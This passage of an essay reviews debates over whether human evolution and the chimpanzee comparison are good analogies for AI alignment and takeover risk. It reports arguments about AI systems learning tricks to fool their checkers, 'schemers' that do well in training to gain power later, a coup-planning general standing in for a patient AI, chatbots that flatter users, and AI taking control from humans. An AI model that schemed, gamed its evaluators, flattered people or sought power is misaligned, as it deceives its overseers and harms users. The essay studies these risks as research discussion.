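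Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning methods bear on AI safety, offered a different argument, based on learning without new data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games in a similar way and reached superhuman play within days. The language models of 2023 could not learn this way, and Byrnes suggested that progress might be abrupt once somebody made it work in equally general systems. Another researcher objected that any large and sudden improvement in algorithms would have the same effect, and saw no reason to expect this one to arrive more suddenly than others.

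Pope's description of such learning helps show where it could run away. A developer trains a model on data and has it produce many outputs. A checker scores them, and the developer trains the next model on the best ones. The cycle can repeat for as long as higher scores mean better work. In chess the rules settle who won, and in mathematics a program can check a proof, so progress can go very far. There is no easy, reliable way to check which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better, so in those areas the scores eventually stop tracking quality. Mowshowitz added that each new model would inherit any tricks the last one had learned for fooling the checker, and might get better at them. In that case the same process would affect both ability and goals.

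None of these routes depends on what happened to our ancestors. To that extent, Pope's argument succeeds. The human leap adds little to the case for a sudden jump in AI, and people who expect one need to argue from how AI research works, as many of them now do.

Readers disagree about whether the warning about goals depends on a sudden jump in abilities. *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that if abilities grow continuously, even if quickly, researchers can learn from each system before they face the next, and so will have many attempts. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast jump. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger points out that in the book's fictional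 chapters, the disaster unfolds with AI stuck for a while at around human level. He compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Collier is right that gradual progress gives developers more chances to correct mistakes, but they may not recognise those mistakes.

### Fresh brains and new surroundings

Pope separately argues, about goals, that foragers and modern people are two training runs on different data. In the usual account, evolution trained humans on the savannah, and they misbehaved when they later met the modern world. Pope objects that nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah. A modern child has a new brain that learns from modern experiences, and comes to like ice cream by eating it and enjoying it. On this view, it is no surprise that foragers and modern people turn out differently, and comparing them does not show one trained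 system changing its behaviour when it meets something new.

This is a good objection to treating the taste for sweet things as an example of distribution shift inside a trained mind. Mowshowitz thought it made matters worse. If what people end up wanting depends so heavily on the data and conditions of their upbringing, he argued, then what an AI wants will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. Pope was baffled by this reply and asked where else a system's goals could come from, given that developers choose the data and the conditions. Pope meant that developers control the factors that shape a system's goals, while Mowshowitz doubted that they know what effects those factors have.

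Part of the warning also holds despite the objection. Humans evolved to find sweetness rewarding because it went with calories, and in the modern world it often doesn't. Each new brain inherits this old reward. The mismatch is therefore between the reward and the purpose it served, which corresponds in AI to a developer choosing a poor training target. In the terms Hubinger and colleagues introduced, this makes the sweet tooth look like a failure of outer alignment, although the usual comparison presents it as a failure of inner alignment.

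In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope proposed that people who want evidence about goals should look at individual human lives. Each person is a separate case of a learning process producing values, whereas the species evolved only once. He admits that human learning covers a tiny part of the range of possible minds and that this greatly limits what anyone can conclude from it about AI, but he thinks evolution is an even worse guide.

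Some people think selection and gradient descent are more alike than this. One researcher has argued that, under simplifying assumptions and with small enough steps, mutating and selecting amounts to taking a noisy step down the slope of the error. The luckiest copy of the toy network in the first section behaved this way, moving downhill but very inefficiently. Others note that a species adapting to one habitat can lose traits it needed in another, much as a network trained on a second task often gets worse at the first. A sceptic replied that people had noticed all these parallels only afterwards, and asked for a case in which thinking about evolution had led to a discovery about neural networks. He could name several discoveries that had come from thinking about the brain. In any case, the resemblance is between the steps themselves, while Pope's objection is that selection adjusts a genome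 that will later grow a learner, whereas gradient descent adjusts the learner directly.

### MacAskill's list and the single training run

William MacAskill's 2025 review of the book approaches the matter from the developers' side. His most basic point is that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would go on maximising their fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers *are* trying to produce systems that behave well in new conditions. He then lists four things they can do that evolution could not:

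- They can watch an AI's behaviour in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to bring out the worst in it.
- They can shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout training, where evolution had to choose among randomly varied genomes.
- They can look inside the system, at least partially, to see what it is doing.
- They can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly rewarded.

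Jeremy Gillen accepted that the differences are real but said they don't address the book's argument. In his reading, the book uses evolution to show how hard it is to predict the goals one training run will produce, by which he means gradient descent on a training set without human intervention. MacAskill's list is about the whole project of building an AI, in which people look at results and make changes.

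One reader replied by asking which items on the list could not apply to a single run, and thought it unfair to hold MacAskill to a distinction the book does not clearly draw. Another defended MacAskill's summary by arguing that when a book makes an argument, considers an objection and answers it, a reviewer who finds the answer weak may reasonably report that the argument stands alone.

Gillen is right about testing a system and looking inside it, since both help only if somebody acts on the findings. His distinction works less well for detailed shaping, because gradient descent adjusts individual weights at every step of every run, whether or not anyone is watching. This differs from evolution within a single run, which is where Gillen says MacAskill should have looked. Training against a desire for power can also be part of a run, if the developers include it in the reward. However, detailed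 shaping makes a system fit its training target more closely. It doesn't help to choose between two goals that would earn the same reward, which was the problem with the red doors.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* emphasizes that developers, like breeders, have control that evolution lacked. Developers control the training data, which lets them address this difficulty more directly. A developer who suspects that a maze-solving system is pursuing red things rather than doors can add some blue doors. Ancestral humans never encountered sucralose, so evolution could not select against those who would have preferred it to honey. However, adding data only helps if someone thinks of the relevant case, and with more capable systems the important cases may be ones that nobody has thought of.

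Bensinger agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but he thinks they will probably not be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He imagines a ruler who feels safe because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The ruler has plenty of time to test the general, but in every test until the last, the general has too few soldiers to carry out a coup. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and trained him to stop wondering whether a coup would work yet, that training would still have to hold on the day a coup could succeed.

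The example is a serious problem for the first and third items on MacAskill's list. However, it assumes that the general would like to seize power, and the evolution comparison was supposed to help show that an AI would. It also leaves out any help from earlier AI systems. MacAskill pictures people aligning a system somewhat below human level, then using it to help align the next one, and so on. Bensinger expects such systems to contribute almost nothing to alignment before they become dangerous. MacAskill replied that he could see how present work might be insufficient, but not how anybody could be so *confident* that it is. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition, and wants to pursue many partial remedies at once. His list supports that kind of position quite well, because it gives reasons to expect developers to do better than evolution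 did without showing that they will do well enough.

### Byrnes's mapping and the story of Ev

Most of these objections are to comparing natural selection to gradient descent. In his reply to Pope's essay, Byrnes instead compares natural selection to the whole field of AI research, in which groups whose methods do well on benchmarks attract funding and imitators, and other methods die out. He compares a human lifetime of learning to a single training run.

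He used this mapping to claim that the world already meets Pope's three conditions. Developers start training runs deliberately, and some of those runs use a training signal that doesn't refer to human values, such as predicting the next word or beating a benchmark. Gradient descent takes vastly more steps than the competition among research groups does. At least some developers will let a run finish before they test the result carefully. Byrnes said his answer depended on whether careless developers will still have influence when the stakes are high and whether one group's run could produce abilities that earlier systems lacked, and he thought both were true.

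This defence of the sudden jump is only partly convincing. In Pope's account, the human leap came from passing on learning that had previously died with each learner. AI researchers have always passed on what they learned by publishing papers, sharing code and copying what worked. Byrnes's version therefore has the two levels and the difference in speed, but not the store of learning that was being lost.

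The mapping is more useful for thinking about goals, because it separates two gaps that the original comparison treats as one. People do not simply pursue whatever would bring them the most reward over a lifetime, and they do not pursue genetic fitness either. Likewise, an AI's goals may differ both from what scored well in training and from what its developers wanted. In another discussion that used this mapping, an optimist argued that the second gap should be much smaller for AI, since developers can specify what they want in far more detail than evolution could. His opponent was not sure the difference was so large. He guessed that it takes about 50 years to see a person's genetic fitness, while developers judge a system over something like five months, about a hundred times shorter. But an AI can do a great deal of thinking in five months. The optimist answered that contraception appeared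 only after tens of thousands of years of human evolution, so the original warning was about a period much longer than one life.

A critic had complained that evolution only sets the conditions under which minds learn, rather than growing the minds itself, and that people like ice cream because they have eaten it. Byrnes said he did not find the evolution comparison useful either, and offered a story based on learning within a lifetime.

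He imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, and then has to decide what they should find rewarding. She doesn't want them to get injured, so she adds pain. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and connects it to a reward that grows stronger with hunger. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the design until they do well, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

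When Ev comes back, she finds people who refuse to walk under ladders and care a great deal about the position of Jupiter. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. Others stay at home and explore imaginary landscapes on a screen, because of a drive she gave them to learn about their surroundings. Ev could perhaps have foreseen some of this in outline, but hardly in detail.

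In this story, Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime of learning stands for a training run, and adult humans stand for the finished AI systems. This answers several objections. Unlike evolution, Ev has intentions. She designs the reward and tests the results, and the learning happens in individual brains, where Pope wanted people to look for evidence. Her humans still surprise her because she chose rewards that suited the world she knew, and they later built a different world.

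It is less clear how much of the trouble comes from Ev's long absence, because developers who noticed their systems taking the equivalent of Ozempic could change the reward and train again. Byrnes includes the absence because he expects some future AI systems to act on their own for long periods, inventing technology without detailed human approval, so the warning depends on that expectation being right. Ev also had to invent every drive from scratch, whereas today's most capable systems learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which, as Collier points out, carries human values and ways of thinking. So far, she adds, their misbehaviour has had fairly familiar motives. A human salesman, for example, would understand why a chatbot flatters its users, since flattery keeps them coming back.

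## The case that evolution succeeded with humans

Pope and MacAskill accept that humans came to want things other than genetic fitness, but argue that AI training need not have a similar result. Other critics reject the example itself because they think human evolution turned out well by the standards of natural selection. In their view, anyone who insists on drawing a lesson from it should be a little more hopeful about AI.

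### Counting copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes. He writes that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He accuses Soares of criticizing one detail of the design and ignoring the result. In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he adds that an explicit desire for fitness would have been a poor design, because a brain that runs on 20 watts cannot work out how each meal will affect its great-grandchildren. A set of drives that need less computation works better. He also does not think it matters that many people have no children, because in many species most individuals never breed.

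Most estimates put the human population just before farming began, some 12,000 years ago, at between one and ten million. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives 2.49 billion for 1950 and about 8.3 billion for 2026. The population has therefore grown roughly a thousandfold or more since everyone foraged, and has more than tripled within one lifetime. Wild chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most, though this is partly because people have cleared their forests.

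Cannell also writes that if evolution had failed, a species would have become so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out, and we might now be digging up cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. Nobody has found such cities, but no other species seems to have reached the point of building one, so humans are the only trial. Laplace's rule, which gave a two-thirds chance of another mismatch after one mismatch, gives a one-third chance of failure after one success. Even one third may be too low, because a species that had died out could not observe its own failure, as Cannell acknowledges.

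A researcher who writes as TekhneMakre raised a more basic objection. Selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals* in the same population, which does not always make them more numerous. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but also lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads, by 10 per cent once the whole species has it. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads to the whole species. Each individual then leaves 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 descendants where it used to leave 1, and the species shrinks by 5.5 per cent a generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

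Cannell replied that a gene like this would eventually destroy the groups that carried it, and that organisms have evolved defences against selfish DNA. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (Fromhage and Jennions, 2018) supports the claim about defences. Some genes spread while reducing the spread of unlinked genes, for example by lowering sperm production, and counter-selection across the rest of the genome eventually neutralises them. But the genes that resist them spread because resisting helps those genes get passed on, whether or not it helps the species. TekhneMakre accepts that species also compete, but thinks nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within the species, and most biologists would agree.

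TekhneMakre is right about what selection favours, but neither side can use that measure to judge a whole species. When one version of a gene becomes more common, its rivals become less common, so neither a population of eight billion nor a future decline would show that the species had succeeded or failed. Cannell's count shows that the species multiplied. It does not show whether people want what selection favoured, or whether the gap between what they want and what it favoured will widen.

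### Whether selection aims at fitness

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, questions the warning's assumption that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He thinks this is misleading shorthand, because fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not something selection aims at.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, each with two copies of a gene for colour, and 120 of the 200 copies are the pale version. All 36 moths with two pale copies look pale enough to breed, along with 36 of the 48 mixed moths and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each of these contributes 100 sex cells to the next generation, those cells carry 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the pale version is therefore 5,400 / 120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The breeder was trying to produce pale moths,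 not fit ones, and the two fitness values measure how much he favoured paleness.

Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England's industrial cities, soot made dark peppered moths harder to see than pale ones, so dark moths became common. When the air cleared, the pale ones came back. "Fitness" increased both times, but the favoured colour reversed. Average fitness doesn't always rise, either. A bush that evolves a trunk can take its neighbours' light and water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and grow trunks with energy that could have gone into fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

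On this reading, selection gave humans a mixture of desires, including desires to have sex, have children, gain status and make things, and a complicated way of weighing them against each other. Sotala argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Foragers have to carry small children between camps and generally have fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. Some foraging societies practised infanticide, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia one team of anthropologists recorded it after 54 of 141 births. People in rich countries who have one child or none may be weighing the same desires in new circumstances. In one 2022 study, 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78 per cent had or wanted them. So humans have mostly kept the drives that selection favoured, and Sotala expects an AI that trains on one constant criterion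 to keep its drives even more reliably.

Much of this is ordinary biology. Since Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made the case in the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists have held that animals carry out particular adaptations and do not calculate their fitness. But fitness has a bigger role in biology than Sotala's breeder suggests. Fromhage and Jennions argue that under a wide range of conditions, organisms should "appear designed as if to maximise their inclusive fitness", provided that biologists define it properly. Their prediction is about how organisms look to a biologist and does not cover what the organisms want.

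One reader accepted most of Sotala's biology but thought the warning still held, because reinforcement learning also has moving objectives. When a Go program trains against other versions of itself, a trick that beats weak opponents earns reward only until the opponents learn to defend against it. The reader also objected to the example of the moth breeder, who chose a colour first and then arranged for moths of that colour to survive. In the wild, a colour spreads because moths that have it survive.

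Sotala answered that a won game of Go always looks much the same, with more territory on the winner's side, whereas selection can completely reverse which traits it favors. For example, some bacteria make a toxin together with its antidote. This helps them until every surviving competitor has the antidote, after which making the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote then wastes energy too, and once no bacteria have it, the toxin is useful again. He compared this to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The reader replied that successful reproduction also always looks much the same, in that it leaves many descendants.

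The reader's argument is stronger. Predicting what will happen to dark moths when the soot clears requires knowing that birds eat the moths they can see, not just that selection has been favouring dark ones. Leaving descendants explains why the favoured traits reverse, while a list of those traits only records the reversals. AI developers don't stick to one criterion either, since they score a model on predicting text in pre-training and on quite different things afterwards.

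Sotala's claim about drives holds up better. He later separated two versions of the warning. He accepts the weaker one, that a drive persists regardless of why selection favoured it, so its effects may change by some unknown amount when circumstances do. The stronger version is that behaviour will depart unrecognisably from the training target, and he denies that human history shows this.

The reader thought the weaker version was alarming enough, because an abstract drive can suddenly produce actions that nobody has taken before. People always feared disease and cared about others, but for nearly all of history they could do nothing about smallpox. Then they wiped it out in a very short time, and an observer might have thought a new desire had appeared from nowhere. Sotala replied that people thousands of years ago would have understood that desire and might have cheered. He thinks we would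 usually be happy with the result if AI systems extended their drives into new situations like this. But the ancients would have cheered because they shared the drive. The example is reassuring only about an AI that already has roughly the right drives, which was the point in dispute.

### Some descendants, or as many as possible

The post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further than Sotala and says that most people do want to spread their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but doubt that they care about genes as such. The post replies that this confuses two meanings of "gene", a stretch of DNA and a unit of heredity. Selection acts on units of heredity. If it favoured copies of the molecule, animals would fill each cell with spare copies of their genome, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even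 get rid of their nuclei. Selection favours producing new individuals who have one's traits, whatever those traits are written in. Someone who hopes for a future full of people rather like themselves therefore already wants roughly what selection favours.

The point about molecules is correct, and it weakens the second section's argument about parents who would accept a treatment that replaced their children's DNA. If the children kept their traits and could pass them on, little that matters for selection would be lost. Steven Byrnes made a related point in reply to Cannell, that the history of life so far fits selection for DNA molecules and selection for anything that works like DNA equally well. We therefore can't tell from that history which of the two to count. If people one day move their minds onto computers and leave biology behind, the number of DNA molecules will fall to zero, while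 the number of inherited patterns might rise sharply.

However, wanting some descendants is very different from wanting as many as possible, and Soares's thought experiments are about that difference. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves the same evolutionary function better, by calculating which places are safe and have plenty of food and directing you to them. If losing your taste for art made you less attractive to partners, the person would adjust your looks to compensate. Most people would refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many grandchildren they could expect.

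Soares then makes a harsher offer, in which you die now and are replaced by something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can. This would be close to the best offer imaginable to a being that cared only about genetic fitness, but it sounds horrible to nearly everyone else. Soares says he would gladly accept if the replacement pursued what he himself would value on full reflection, so for him, at least, the problem is the replacement's goal rather than dying. The same test works for traits instead of genes. TekhneMakre feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and few people would feel differently about copies of themselves.

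Soares hopes everyone will agree that humans do not maximise fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. He also believes that the future would not be good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, though he admits this is more open to dispute. He expects the gap between what the AI pursues and what is good to grow as the AI becomes more powerful, just as he expects people to depart further from fitness as they gain power. He concedes that evolution never wanted anything, but this does not reassure him, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as goals.

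In the dialogue, Cannell argued that some individuals do pursue fitness hard. Some men go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and a few have committed crimes to do it. He also cited Elon Musk, whose drives are leading him to have many children without any conscious plan. TekhneMakre accepted the most determined sperm donors, and perhaps Genghis Khan, as examples, but not Musk, who could have vastly more children by donating sperm if he wanted to. The general lack of interest in sperm banks, which Yudkowsky and Soares also point to, is better evidence of what people want than the number of children they have.

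During the exchange, TekhneMakre conceded that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan or care about the future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a capable agent that pursues another. The term avoids attributing goals to evolution and keeps the part of the warning that matters for AI.

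A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argued that people have babies at a rate far better than chance but far below what they could manage, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. The reader would probably call an AI with the same relationship to its training signal misaligned. Byrnes thought the real dispute was over how often a system will fail catastrophically at its training target if nobody takes special care. He guessed that Soares would say more than 90 per cent. His own estimate was perhaps 50 per cent for the kind of learning algorithm he expects, and he did not think human evolution resembled that algorithm closely enough to change the figure.

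### What birth rates add

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a global fertility rate of 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run without migration, and more than half of all countries are below that. The world population is still growing, mainly because so many of today's young people were born when fertility rates were higher. The United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100.

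More recent work is more pessimistic. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity has probably already fallen below replacement fertility for the first time. (Where more girls die before adulthood, replacement takes more than 2.1 births per woman, so a global rate of about 2.2 may not be enough.) Their paper projects that world population will peak in 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

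On whether the species multiplied, these figures leave Cannell's answer alone. Even the gloomier forecast has billions of people alive for generations.

They are weaker evidence than one might expect of whether individuals want fitness. For most of prehistory the population barely grew, so the average woman can have had only slightly more than two children who survived to have children of their own. A rate near two is not new, but the reason for it has changed. Hunger and disease used to hold the number down, whereas many parents today could feed and raise several more children than they choose to have. The fall in births as people grew richer is hard to reconcile with a strong desire for as many descendants as possible, but it fits Sotala's mixture of desires well.

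Cannell and TekhneMakre's main disagreement about evidence concerned whether the gap will widen. Cannell would count only what has already happened. He rightly said that it is circular to predict that humans will die out because of AI and then use that prediction to argue that AI is dangerous. But TekhneMakre pointed out that people's stated intentions are also part of the historical record, and many people hope to abandon DNA altogether. Birth rates provide another kind of evidence, unrelated to AI. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered. They conclude that low fertility is likely to persist. It might not, but one can expect the gap to grow for a while without assuming an AI disaster.

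Cannell thinks populations are safer than individuals because the oddities of individuals average out, and he applies this directly to AI. A population could be perfectly aligned even if almost none of its members were. He therefore expects a world with many AI systems to go fairly well, and is much more worried about a single system taking over. He estimates that if one medieval person had gained control of the world by magic, humanity would have had only a 50 to 90 per cent chance of still scoring well on fitness.

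Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and found that the country-specific trend was downwards in 219 of them, with none levelling off. Billions of people with very different lives have moved in the same direction. AI systems trained in similar ways on similar data could well do the same.

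### Endless selection at today's technology

Low birth rates might eventually recover. One of Cannell's readers expected selection to favour people who love having children over people who merely enjoy sex. Another replied that high-fertility communities differ from their neighbours mostly in culture, and that their members can be drawn away from it. If 1 per cent of the population belonged to a community that doubled every generation, while everyone else only replaced themselves, the community would be in the majority after seven generations, or about two centuries. But if half of its children left in each generation, it would not grow.

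Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses a longer version of this scenario. His subject is whether an AI might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, and he calls a system that does this a schemer. He asks readers to imagine that human technology stays frozen at its present level and selection goes on for a vastly longer time. Three sorts of people might come to dominate:

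- people who value genetic fitness, or something very like it, for its own sake;
- people who value something closely tied to fitness, such as having as many children as possible, and who never think about fitness itself;
- people with other long-term goals who maximise their fitness because it will give those goals more power in the end.

The AI counterparts are a system whose goal is to do what its training rewards, a system with a very good proxy goal, and a schemer. Carlsmith thinks people today are most like the system with a proxy goal, except that their proxies, such as pleasure and status, are not very good. Most people, for example, could easily have more children than they do. Humans also came to understand natural selection only recently, so it has had almost no time to act on people who know what it favours.

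He has no firm prediction. A commenter on *Deconfusing AI and evolution* guessed that a few thousand generations with today's technology would make human society bizarre. Carlsmith finds it plausible that ideological groups with long time horizons would win, since many of the groups that now come closest to maximising reproduction seem to be like that. Human values would not have to change much for this to happen. People who care about the very distant future mostly started with the same ordinary kindness as everyone else and extended it, although what happens in a trillion years has never affected selection.

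Carlsmith lists several reasons the comparison is loose. Selection acts on genomes that build brains, ideas also undergo selection, and nothing in the human case clearly corresponds to an AI's chance of escaping its developers. He suggests bringing the comparison closer to AI training by imagining that selection acts directly on whole brains, which already contain the concept of fitness.

Even in its loose form, the thought experiment shows a weakness in judging alignment by the score. All three sorts of people would have enormous families and score equally on Cannell's count. If technology then started advancing again, and machines became a better source of power than descendants, the people who had children as a means to some other goal would stop having them.

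## The chimpanzee comparison and the objections to it

The chimpanzee comparison is about what humans became able to do, whereas the argument from human evolution is about what they came to want. People use the comparison to support three different claims about AI. The first is about power, and rests on the fact that the fate of chimpanzees and gorillas now depends more on people than on the apes themselves. The second is that a small improvement in AI might enormously increase its ability, as a fairly small change in brains did for humans. The third is that the way people treat chimpanzees suggests how a far more capable AI might treat people. An objection to one claim often doesn't apply to the other two.

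### Who decides what happens to gorillas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim about power in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains. If machines became more intelligent than people in general, our fate would depend on them as the gorillas' fate now depends on us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". According to The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

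This claim does not imply that gorillas are badly off, because a gorilla in a well-guarded national park depends on people as much as one in a forest that a company is about to log.

The obvious objection is that no ape designed, trained or tested humans first, as people will do with AI. Bostrom himself counts it as our one advantage that "we get to make the first move". A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) describes the apes' ancestors as inadvertently producing a physically weaker but cleverer species, which then pushed their kind to the margins. *the selfish machine* adds that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and that most organisms will destroy a rival if they can get away with it. An AI would have a different origin, so it may not want to dominate anyone.

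Both points are mainly about what an AI will want. Parents can do a lot to raise a kind daughter, but they may still depend on her completely when they are ninety. Their influence on her character makes that dependence safer but doesn't remove it.

The objection does affect the claim about power in one way, because developers can choose how much power to give AI systems, and chimpanzees had no such choice about humans. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, a vote, an income and people who listen to them. People may decide not to give AI systems much of this power. If a company sells an AI's work and keeps the money, the AI does not get richer by being clever. This safeguard works only as long as every developer with a sufficiently capable system keeps choosing it.

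### Leopards, elephants and gnats

The chimpanzee comparison uses only one pair of species. The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, which its author calls "underinformed musings", considers others. Chimpanzees are presumably much cleverer than the leopards that share their forests, but they do not control the leopards, which quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area wipes out its enemies or runs the local ecosystem. Grace similarly notes that elephants have not in any sense beaten gnats.

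The post concludes that some qualitative difference divides humans from all other animals, and that being smarter matters much less between two species on the same side of that divide. The author considers it an open question whether another such divide separates humans from future AI, and sees no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that one does.

Readers suggested several things that might set humans apart. One thought that a large brain's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only once an animal can make weapons better than other animals' natural ones. Another thought shelter and stored food came first. Several suggested passing on knowledge, which would also explain why the difference took so long to show.

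Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas a trained AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. One reader imagined being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carried on as normal, and expected to be overwhelmed by developments after a few days awake. The others would not have to be any cleverer to have this effect, because they would live through thirty days for each of the reader's.

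Another objection is that the cleverer side may not win even a direct contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, a rational opponent's best choice is to swerve, and throwing out the wheel takes no great intelligence. People might be able to hold out against an AI in the same way, but only while they could still do it serious damage, which chimpanzees as a species cannot do to humans.

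The leopards are a good counterexample to the slogan that the smarter animal wins, but not to the narrower claim that a party far enough ahead in whatever abilities give control will end up in control. That claim is nearly true by definition, so the real disagreement is about which abilities give control and how suddenly an AI could acquire them.

### How much a bigger brain explains

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until they are far more intelligent than people. One of his arguments was that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world, so exceptional intelligence does not bring exceptional power.

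In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning would not rule out humans. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but that doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. He also explained why we learn so little from differences between people. Suppose a mental ability requires ten separate genetic parts, and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too rare for selection to favour the parts. Complicated brain machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein's brain had much the same machinery as everyone else's, and it was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster.

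This is a strong reply to Chollet, whose argument would have ruled out the human case. The claim about speed goes further. Human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains and evolved in a few million years, a short time for so large a change in what a species can do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky infers from the growth of human ancestors' brains that each addition brought increasing returns, since selection would otherwise have been unlikely to keep enlarging an organ that uses so much energy. If AI has a similar threshold, a system just below it might seem unremarkable and the next one might transform the world.

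Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, answered this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He said selection favoured whatever helped a chimpanzee live as a chimpanzee, which overlaps only slightly with being good at science, technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but selection did little to favour them. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly.

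Something similar would happen if a school that had trained its pupils only as runners added swimming. Their swimming times would improve dramatically in the first few months because nobody had worked on swimming before. Christiano expects AI to improve more steadily because developers are always working to make it useful and take the easy gains as they find them.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines both halves of this argument and finds each plausible but unproven. Selection may have neglected culture, but culture may also have been of little use to animals without certain other abilities. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts for about ten handovers on average. At 95 per cent it lasts for about twenty, so a slight improvement in memory or attention could double how long a group keeps its skills. This would be another threshold of the kind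 Kulveit described, and AI might have one too. The post gives this explanation a 40 per cent chance of being the main one and Christiano's a 45 per cent chance. The remaining 15 per cent goes to the possibility that cultural skills were too complicated for chimpanzees to evolve.

Developers can also miss good ideas. Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. An overlooked idea may have a larger effect if somebody finds it late, when much more computing power is available. And developers who want a generally useful system may have to train it on whatever they can measure, in which case they too will be selecting for something other than what they care about. The post assigns only a 30 per cent probability to people continually pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

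Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano is that selection shaped brains for chipping flint and outwitting neighbours, and those brains later proved able to design nuclear power stations, so a small change can produce very general ability, whatever selection was favouring at the time. This shows that such changes exist, but not that a developer who is looking for them and tests every intermediate system would cross the whole distance in one step. The chimpanzee comparison is poor evidence for the claim about speed because nobody was looking for such changes in that case.

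### A genius in the Stone Age

Another problem with the claim is that human brains changed long before human power did. Humans had essentially modern brains for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quoted the writer David Chapman, who says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That is probably an exaggeration, because, as another reader pointed out, early humans already depended on techniques they had to learn from one another, such as cooking and grinding their food. But rockets and antibiotics came from accumulated knowledge, as in Pope's account of the human leap, not from any recent improvement in the brain.

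Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's advantages come from other people's intelligence. Grace concludes that nobody should expect a machine slightly cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

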